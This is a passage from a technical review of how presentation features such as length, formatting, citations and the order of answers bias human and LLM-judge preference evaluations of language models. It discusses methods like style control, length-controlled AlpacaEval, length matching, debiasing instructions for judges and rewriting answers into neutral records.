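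| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to 0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to 0.199 |

Formatting control lowers the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but these results are not independent. The comparisons all use the same two rankings and share many models, and a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Every interval includes zero, though FrontierMath's barely does. The main test, the comparison with the Epoch index, also leaves out the two models whose live ranks changed most, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because the index had no matching versions of them.

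Even a precisely measured change in correlation with the benchmarks would be hard to interpret. Suppose voters like bold text for no good reason, and the most capable models happen to use a lot of it. The raw ranking then agrees with the benchmarks partly by coincidence, and a control that removes only bias will lower the agreement. Now suppose bold text helps readers, and weaker models use it most. Controlling for it then removes credit for real helpfulness but raises agreement with the benchmarks. A fall in correlation therefore does not prove over-adjustment, and a rise would not have proved that the control removed bias.

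Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of helpfulness. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions and ARC-AGI-2 of abstract visual puzzles, whereas users ask for explanations in the largest identified group of Compar:IA prompts. A clear explanation and a muddled one can reach the same answer, and a multiple-choice test would give them the same score. Benchmark results can indicate whether a ranking tracks reasoning and technical skill, but they are little help in judging whether a well-placed heading made an answer more useful.

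In contrast, formatting control slightly raises the ranking's correlation with all four LMArena rankings that Zilinskas and colleagues tried, by 0.008 to 0.072, though every interval again includes zero. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. The evidence supports that recommendation better than it supports Compar:IA's choice to show the adjusted ranking by default.

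### Citations in scientific answers

Citations are harder to classify than bold text because they may lead to evidence for a claim or may only make an answer look well researched. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on chatbots that search the web, users favoured answers with more citations whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, but does not adjust for other differences between the answers.

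Researchers voting on answers in their own fields seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) recruited 102 of them to compare answers that cite scientific papers. An added citation that supported the answer had a coefficient of 0.155, and one that was irrelevant or contradicted the answer had a coefficient of −0.154. The raw number of citations barely mattered (0.039), and length had a coefficient of 0.141, lower than in general arenas. Possible reasons are the voters' expertise and SciArena's conversion of all answers to a standard format before showing them, which removes some differences in presentation.

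Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons with a mixed-effects logistic regression, in which some effects can vary between groups. Each language model has its own strength, as in a Bradley-Terry model, but the effect of length or citations can differ by subject, type of question and pair of models. Ordinary style control assumes that one coefficient fits every request. They report the average effect across groups in percentage points of win probability.

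Hou and colleagues separate the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure with Shannon entropy:

$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Six citations to six different papers give 2.58, as do twelve citations split evenly among six papers. Six citations split evenly between two papers give 1.

They also control for length and for unique content, meaning the share of an answer's content that is missing from the other answer. A language model estimates this share by comparing the meanings of words in the two answers. The estimate ignores whether the extra content is correct, so it controls for the amount of extra content but not its quality.

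The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The last four columns show results for LLM judges that chose between the same answers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | 1.8* | 7.5* | 5.2* | 6.2* | 7.0* |
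| Number of citations | −3.5* | −2.1* | 1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Length | −1.2 | 10.1* | 11.1* | 9.4* | 0.0 |
| Unique content | 4.2* | 11.3* | 13.5* | 18.0* | 9.2* |

Researchers preferred more varied citations but fewer of them, whereas SciArena's own regression gave the number of citations a small positive coefficient. The two results are compatible because they measure different effects. When diversity is held fixed, as in the example with twelve citations, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited. The negative effect is therefore best read as a dislike of repetition or clutter, not as evidence that an answer would do better with fewer sources.

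Length has a positive coefficient in SciArena's regression but no clear effect in Hou and colleagues' study. Hou and colleagues changed several things at once, so unique content may not be the only reason for the difference. But we would expect this difference if researchers prefer longer answers for the additional material they contain. In that case, a style control that includes length but doesn't measure content would remove credit for that material.

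The results above may not generalise, because a smaller dataset gave partly different ones. It consisted of 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, all between the same two models, judged by annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. Citation diversity again helped (by 11.7 points) and the number of citations again hurt (by 6.5), but length added 21.4 points and unique content added nothing. The regression for these votes has no term for which model wrote the answer. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the regression would attribute the rest of that model's advantages to length.

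Llama, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured length even after the controls. Their effects were larger than the researchers' for most features. This may partly be because a language model set to give its most likely verdict varies less than a group of people does. The relative sizes of the effects within each judge matter more. Llama gave unique content about as much weight as length, whereas the researchers rewarded unique content and showed no clear preference for length. Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, had no preference for length but strongly penalised extra citations.

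Another difference in ResearchQA is that people penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citation marks did not match the reference list, while no LLM judge clearly did. This may be because only the researchers could look up the cited papers. But when Hou and colleagues altered only an answer's reference list, by changing the publication years or scrambling the titles, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than impossible years in the future, so it is doubtful that the judges were checking whether the references were valid.

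### Clinicians' choices and safety ratings

Ratings from qualified people come closer to measuring an answer's quality than unique content does, which measures how much information the answer contains. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for answers that were misleading or clinically unsafe.

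The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received negative harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last in preference. Differences between models reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the quality of the answers, because the models were tested on different cases. Clinicians in different specialties chose which models to test, and some models also had to interpret heart tracings, which they did very badly.

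Comparisons within a pair avoid this problem. In 5,168 of them, the same clinician chose an answer and rated both. The chosen answer had the worse harmlessness rating in 4.0% of cases and the worse accuracy rating in 2.1%. The ratings were equal far more often, in 42.0% of cases for harmlessness and 36.9% for accuracy. Elhassan and colleagues count a tie as no safety advantage, and find that 19.8% of chosen answers had no advantage on any criterion. This supports their warning that a preference ranking is not a safety ranking. It is weaker evidence that presentation overrides safety, because a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on some other basis.

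They then used McFadden's pseudo-R² to find which features predict the choices. It measures how much a regression improves on one with no features, from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Surface: length, and ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Behaviour: refusing, or referring the patient onward | 0.0002 |
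| All of them | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does. Their surface features include clarity and completeness, but these are clinicians' judgements of quality, and a complete medical answer may be a safer one. The study gives no separate figure for length, so its decomposition cannot be used to estimate length's share of the preference. Winning answers were longer on average, but that comparison is not adjusted for any other feature.

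The groups also overlap, and each explains most of what the other explains. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. Some of this overlap is probably real, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. But the person who chose the winner also rated it, and may have marked a favoured answer higher on everything.

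Subtracting the influence of all three surface features would remove much of the safety information in the votes. Elhassan and colleagues propose a different adjustment that does not correct for presentation. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, their method reverses the vote before refitting the Bradley-Terry model. This changes the order of the models, and its advantage is that it uses a direct judgement of quality. But it would reverse at most about 6% of the comparisons with both ratings. The many votes between equally rated answers would not change, so any influence of presentation on them would remain in the ranking.

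### Preferences that resist description

The clinical ratings cover only the criteria someone thought to put on the form. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences such criteria can capture. They collected 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for short stories, accepted answers to mathematics questions and decisions on academic papers. They then compared three ways of predicting the outcomes:

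- **Verifiable:** computer programs check the text, for example by running its code or counting its words.
- **Articulable:** a language model also scores the text on criteria written in words, such as whether every step of an argument follows.
- **Full:** a model learns from the texts and outcomes directly, with those scores as additional input.

The gap between the articulable and full predictions estimates how much of a shared preference nobody has put into words. In creative writing and academic peer review, it was between a third and two fifths of the preference the full model could predict. It was smaller in mathematics and programming, but reached 26% and 28% on some tasks.

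A model that learns from raw text can also pick up irrelevant patterns, which would exaggerate the gap. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for spurious features and removed their influence. Depending on the feature, they compared only texts that shared it, deleted it from the text, or used residualization, which means predicting the model's score from the spurious features and subtracting that prediction. In one task, predicting upvotes for stories on Reddit, removing the influence of 70 such features lowered the full model's accuracy from 0.79 to about 0.74. (On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

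In a footnote, they point out that these controls change what the model predicts. A model trained on stories of similar length predicts which story readers prefer among those of similar length, rather than which they prefer overall. If a plot needs two thousand words to develop, the target no longer includes the advantage of writing at that length. Style control in an arena has the same effect, and a developer who trains a model on the adjusted target is no longer training it to write what people chose.

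How adjustment changes what preferences measure also depends on which features someone decides are spurious. Spangher and colleagues used statistical tests, then a language model to classify whether a feature reflects the quality of the work or only its context. For instance, horror prompts may attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, so first-person narration would predict success without improving any story, though in another genre it might improve the story a great deal.

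Removing surface features does not leave a measure of correctness either. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness were at most 0.55 accurate at predicting which answer the asker accepted, little better than chance. Written criteria, such as a brief and clear argument with no gaps, reached 0.65 to 0.66. The programs may be poor at checking informal proofs, so askers probably care about correctness more than 0.55 suggests. But askers also reward clarity, and a control that treats clear writing as mere presentation would remove that part of their preference. When two annotators examined texts that the full model rated highly and the written criteria did not, clear writing was among the qualities they named most often.

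### Features nobody listed

The regressions so far adjust only for features that someone thought to include. Researchers have begun to search preference data automatically for other influences. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), used a language model to turn a set of choices into readable principles that would reproduce them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that describe each item with a few active features out of a larger set. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. One of these concepts was writing several paragraphs with headers, which style control would partly adjust for.

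Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the method to 27,734 pairs of answers and compared people with three LLM judges. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the analyst subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active for any pair. It does not see which answer won.
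3. A language model reads the five pairs in which a feature is strongest and writes a description of it.
4. Another language model reads 100 new pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. The description passes if these decisions match the feature's values more often than chance would allow.

Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed, compared with four for an older statistical technique. To estimate a feature's effect on choices, Wedgwood and colleagues fit a logistic regression with a length control:

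$$P(\text{answer 1 wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

D is 1 if the feature points towards answer 1 and 0 if it points towards answer 2, and x is the standardised difference in word count. Each pair's predicted chance of a win is calculated with D set to 1 and then to 0, and the differences are averaged. The result is the change in win rate associated with the feature when the difference in length is held fixed. The formula contains no other features, so the estimate for each one can still include the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, as it did for headers in the French votes.

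Several of the discovered features are unlikely to be on anyone's list of presentation features. One contrasts concrete structures and measurable processes, which all three LLM judges favoured, with flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty, which people favoured. Another contrasts talk of personal growth and resilience with talk of emotions and empathy. The growth framing lowered win rates among both people and LLM judges, but by at least seven percentage points less among people. A standard control for length and Markdown would leave both preferences in the scores.

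The 32 features predict the LLM judges' choices with an accuracy of only 0.61 to 0.66, on the same scale as before. Networks trained directly on those choices reach 0.81 to 0.84, but few of their features have descriptions that pass the test. Most of what drives the judges' choices is therefore still unnamed. Wedgwood and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so they could not test whether a discovered feature correlates with correctness.

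Researchers who find a feature must still decide whether to control for it. On a Reddit forum for academic advice, many of the discovered features were versions of wordiness and formality, which are easy to treat as presentation. On a legal advice forum, one feature separated detailed advice about the user's situation from telling them to contact the police. That difference could be a matter of style or the most important thing about the answer.

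## Controlling presentation when a language model is the judge

Developers can show an LLM judge the same two answers again with new instructions, or show it edited versions of them. Arena voters have left by the time anyone analyses their votes, so analysts have to rely on regression. The best-known control for LLM judges is also a regression, which predates Arena's style control and works similarly.

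### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers did not adjust for length at first, because the human judges they had studied also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. When the baseline, a preview version of GPT-4, is prompted to give as much detail as possible, it wins 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, compared with 22.9% when prompted to be concise. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

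They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The model term, θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>, is the tested model's general advantage and corresponds to the difference in strengths in a Bradley-Terry model.

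In the length term, ℓ<sub>m</sub> and ℓ<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96, and the result never exceeds 1. The coefficient φ<sub>m</sub> measures how strongly the judge's preference for this model's answers depends on their length.

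The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than on others. γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ terms describe how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. The tested model doesn't affect how hard an instruction is, so this term doesn't take credit away from the model. The term explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

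Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties from all the models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that a new entry on the leaderboard does not change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the predictions:

$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

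Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a φ of 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to the log-odds, which brings the total to 0.41 and the win rate to 60%. Setting the length term to zero leaves only the −0.2, which gives a win rate of 45%.

The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%. Dividing the raw win rate by answer length, for instance, would lose both properties.

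Arena's style control has one length coefficient for all models, whereas here each model has its own. This allows for a judge that rewards one model's extra detail but is indifferent to another's. But a model may write more on the instructions where it has more to say, and φ then partly measures the value of the content, as in the earlier example of completeness. If a model nearly always writes far more than the baseline, few of its comparisons are close to equal length, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Uninformative outputs have scored far higher on the controlled metric than on the raw one, and Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ to limit this.

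They tested the control by asking models for shorter or longer answers. The table gives the raw and then the length-controlled win rate, in per cent, for four of the six models:

| Model | Concise answers, raw → controlled | Ordinary answers, raw → controlled | Detailed answers, raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
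| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Across the models, the variation between the three prompts, relative to each model's average, falls from 25% to 10%. Mixtral's scores become almost equal across the prompts. For the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers narrows only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, although the reduction is larger in log-odds (from 1.07 to 0.62). The remaining gap could be an effect of length that the regression missed. It could also be a fair penalty, because a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. A control that removed every difference between the prompts would also remove that penalty.

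On the March 2024 leaderboard, controlling for length mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model trained by Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

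### What the correlation with Chatbot Arena proves

The control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The 0.98 correlation was the highest of any benchmark Dubois and colleagues knew of in 2024. The improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Agreement with the arena ranking is odd evidence that a length control works, because arena voters favour length too. The comparison used the ordinary arena ranking, some months before Li and colleagues introduced style control. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and accept that its users may attend to surface features. Agreement with these users' votes therefore cannot show that the control has removed the influence of length from the score.

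The correlation can still rise if length influences the judge more than it influences the voters. Suppose one unit of extra length adds 1.0 to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer, but only 0.25 to the log-odds that a voter does. Without any control, the judge overweights each unit by 0.75 relative to the voters. Removing the whole length effect underweights it by only 0.25, so the controlled ranking agrees better with the voters.

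The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 therefore supports the conclusion that GPT-4 as a judge relied on length more than arena voters did, and that removing the effect of length brought its ranking closer to theirs. It doesn't show how much of the voters' own preference was for useful content. Measuring that would require asking people to compare answers of similar length.

### When length carries information

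Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, did this as part of a broader objection to length control. They argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information, so a correction for length removes something that judges are right to value. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

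$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer could not be predicted from the instruction.

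They tested the idea by giving GPT-4 different instructions and having a GPT-4 judge compare the resulting answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Copying an answer out three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail also had win rates below 50%, although their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. These experiments show that both parts affect the judge's choices, but do not test whether the two effects simply add together. Entropy also does not measure whether a reader needed the information.

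Hu and colleagues' alternative to regression, AdapAlpaca, changes the opponent. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every instruction, one for each 200-word range from 0–200 up to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. They then had people make the same comparisons. The table gives win rates in per cent for GPT-4 under three instructions:

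| Instruction to GPT-4 | Standard baseline: people | Standard baseline: judge | Standard baseline: judge, length-controlled | Matched length: people | Matched length: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the length-controlled win rate in the last row (49.4%) is 17.3 points below people's preference (66.7%). That comparison is too harsh. The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate what the judge would choose at equal length, not what people choose at natural lengths, and the closest human figure for that is 58.9%. By this measure, the regression is still 9.5 points too low in the last row. It is 5.6 points too high for the concise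 answers, but only 1.9 points too low for the merely detailed ones.

This is some of the most direct evidence of over-adjustment in an LLM-judged benchmark. People still preferred the fuller answers over competing answers of about the same length, but the regression removed that preference entirely for the answers that were also meant to be relevant and logical. The size of the error is uncertain, though, because the matched references have problems. GPT-4 may have had to pad its answer to a simple question to reach 800 words, which would make that answer easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a length can change its quality. The length ranges are also wide enough to match a 210-word answer with a 390-word one.

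Length matching can also show how much of an apparent improvement is due to longer answers. Hu and colleagues applied it to the open Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, a method of training on preference data. In the largest model, this training lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words. It raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the standard baseline and by 7.0 points against references of matched length. In the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points, so most of the improvement in both models remained after matching for length.

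The more informative answer is sometimes the wrong choice, however. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate overall. When such pairs made up half of the test, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges apparently did well on the original benchmark because the fuller answer was usually right. A length control that preserved all credit for added information would not correct this error, since a confident description of something that isn't in the picture also adds information.

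### Fixing the length in advance

For some tasks, developers can avoid the statistical problem by setting a length before the models write. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries. When no length was set, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

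They then required each summary to be about a tenth as long as its article. Between 40% and 93% of first drafts missed the target by more than 10%, depending on the model, so a word counter checked every draft and the model revised it until it fitted. The average difference in length between winners and losers fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

A single word seems unlikely to account for the remaining advantage. The better summarisers may tend to use slightly more of the space they have, in which case part of the original 74% also reflected quality. Zarei and colleagues have no human judgements to check this against.

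With length nearly equal, the judges were influenced by another irrelevant cue, the position of the summaries in the prompt. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, so swapping the summaries changed their verdict. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can hardly tell two summaries apart. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

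A length limit suits summaries because people often want a summary of a certain size. It is less suitable for open questions, where deciding how much to write is part of answering well.

### Judges differ in their preference for length

The evidence about AlpacaEval comes mostly from one judge, GPT-4. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The scores range from 1, if the judge always chose the longer answer, to −1, if it always chose the shorter. The last column compares answers with Markdown formatting to plain versions of the same content in the same way.

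| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Formatted minus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so its preference for brevity may be weak or due to chance. Its difference from Llama is much too large to dismiss that way. Hou and colleagues found similar variation among judges of scientific answers, three of which favoured longer answers while a fourth did not.

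Soumik also made 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore penalise padding and still reward completeness, as Claude did. Llama and the Gemini models rewarded both completeness and filler.

These differences limit what a regression on length can do. An analyst has to estimate the length coefficient separately for each judge, since a correction that suits Llama would penalise long answers for no reason if Claude were the judge. If a judge ignores padding but rewards completeness, its length coefficient mostly reflects content, and subtracting it would make the judge less accurate.

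Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five judges, and AlpacaEval's control does not include formatting. To see whether formatting makes answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while Llama, Claude and the two Gemini models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o was close to the human figure, at 53%. The sample is small, but it suggests that most judges favor formatting well beyond any benefit to readers.

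None of the mitigation strategies that Soumik compared reduced the preference for length across all the judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score for bias toward formatting, such as bold text, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A combined strategy, which added a scoring rubric and repeated each comparison with the order reversed, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared. But Claude's formatting score under this strategy was 0.73, slightly above the original 0.68.

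### Rechecking AlpacaEval at similar lengths

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) shows how much these choices matter when comparing recent models. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) compared ten models with AlpacaEval's baseline, ten times each. Ayyagari then checked six orderings that no one had published as results but that one might expect, for example because a company sells one model as better than another.

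Ayyagari ranked the models by raw win rate, then applied two length controls. One kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. The other fitted a logistic regression for each model and set the length difference to zero.

All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, contrary to Ayyagari's expectation. The smaller model writes longer answers, but it stayed ahead with every judge under both length controls. The judges also preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers are 43% shorter (1,471 characters against 2,577). With the length controls, the winner between these two depended on the judge and the method. On prompts with answers of similar length, Gemini and Sonnet preferred Opus.

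Another ordering changed with the choice of control. Claude Haiku ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Gemini 2.5 Flash in the raw results and on the length-matched prompts. With the regression, it ranked Flash higher, by 0.863 to 0.854, a gap of less than one percentage point. Two of the other expected orderings held in all three analyses, and the last, between two Llama models, was almost a tie in the raw results.

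Matching avoids assumptions about the shape of the length effect, but it changes which prompts are included in the comparison. The baseline's answers average about 2,050 characters, so a typical answer from Opus is slightly too short for the 25% band and a typical one from Qwen3-235B is slightly too long. The matched comparison therefore relies on prompts where Opus wrote more than usual and Qwen wrote less. Those may be different prompts, and neither model may perform at its usual level on them. When matching and regression agree, as they do for the two Qwen models, the result is much easier to trust than a result from one method alone.

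### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

A simpler approach is to tell the judge what to disregard. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested such instructions with TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer has citations or similar displays of evidence and the other is plain. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports. The judge may choose either answer or declare a tie.

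In 400 pairs, the two answers have the same content but one adds source labels and citation marks, so the right verdict is a tie. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons on the HotpotQA pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%.

A control for length would not have caught this preference. When Zhao and colleagues added empty padding instead of citations, the judges chose the unpadded answer 92% to 100% of the time. When an answer had source labels but not the full evidence, GPT-5.5 still chose it in 58.8% of comparisons.

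Other pairs test whether a judge can still recognise a real difference in quality. Both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the plain one is better supported. Zhao and colleagues made two sets of 100 such pairs from HotpotQA:

- In the soft set, the plain answer is only a little more specific. Two human annotators agreed that it was better in just one pair, and nearly always saw a tie.
- In the moderate set, the cited answer leaves out a necessary step. For example, both answers say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but the cited one omits the fact that connects the Black Seminoles with the group living there. The annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 pairs.

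With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons in the soft set. Strict instructions reduced this to 0%, and the other judges' rates also fell to 0%. The cost appears in the moderate set. This table shows how often each judge chose the better, plain answer there, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
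|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Do not prefer an answer merely for looking cited | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| Correctness first, then completeness of support | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| Declare a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 52.0 |
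| Rewrite both answers before judging | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |

Nearly all the lost decisions became ties, and the judges did not go back to choosing the cited answers. They could still spot errors, choosing the correct answer at least 93% of the time in a separate set of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. But they lost the ability to separate two correct answers when one gave better reasons.

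The collapse under the strictest instruction is unsurprising, because the judges were following its full wording, which tells them to disregard differences in supporting detail and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues treat that instruction as a stress test and put more weight on the one above it, which explicitly allows completeness of support to break a tie. Even so, Claude declared ties in 28.5% of these comparisons and Gemma in 57.0%. Listing things to ignore seems to make some judges reluctant to choose a winner.

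Small changes to the wording of a judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. Claude judged 50 further pairs from FinQA in which the cited answer skips a step in the arithmetic. It chose the better answer 91% of the time under one paraphrase of the correctness-first instruction, but declared a tie every time under a variant that required a tie whenever the final answers matched.

The mildest of the five instructions, a warning not to prefer an answer merely for looking cited, worked best. It reduced wins by the worse answer in the soft set to 0% for all three commercial judges and lowered their scores in the moderate set by at most 3 points. An evaluator could reasonably start with it and make it stricter only if the judges still pick winners between answers with identical content. The moderate set doesn't test how well an instruction reduces the influence of citations, though,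 because the judges already chose the plain answer almost every time without any instruction.

### Rewriting answers into neutral records

The last row of the table shows Zhao and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the presentation out of the judge's sight. It takes two calls to a language model:

1. The model turns both answers into records with fixed fields for the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning, any missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, citation marks and formatting.
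2. The judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

On the moderate pairs, the judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. On the HotpotQA pairs with identical content, the three commercial judges declared a tie every time. Rewriting thus removed the preference for citations that remains under ordinary instructions, without making the judges miss real differences between answers, as strict instructions do.

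Rewriting also changed a small ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of a question-answering system on 200 questions, counting a tie as half a win. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 scored the fully supported version 98.2% with citations and 66.6% without them. After rewriting, the scores were 83.2% and 83.0%. A developer relying on the first pair of scores would have seen a large improvement when the system had only gained citation marks.

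Rewriting uses about four times as many tokens as a single judgement and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. Zhao and colleagues paid roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons using GPT-5.5. This is affordable for a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, but the cost becomes substantial when a developer judges millions of training examples.

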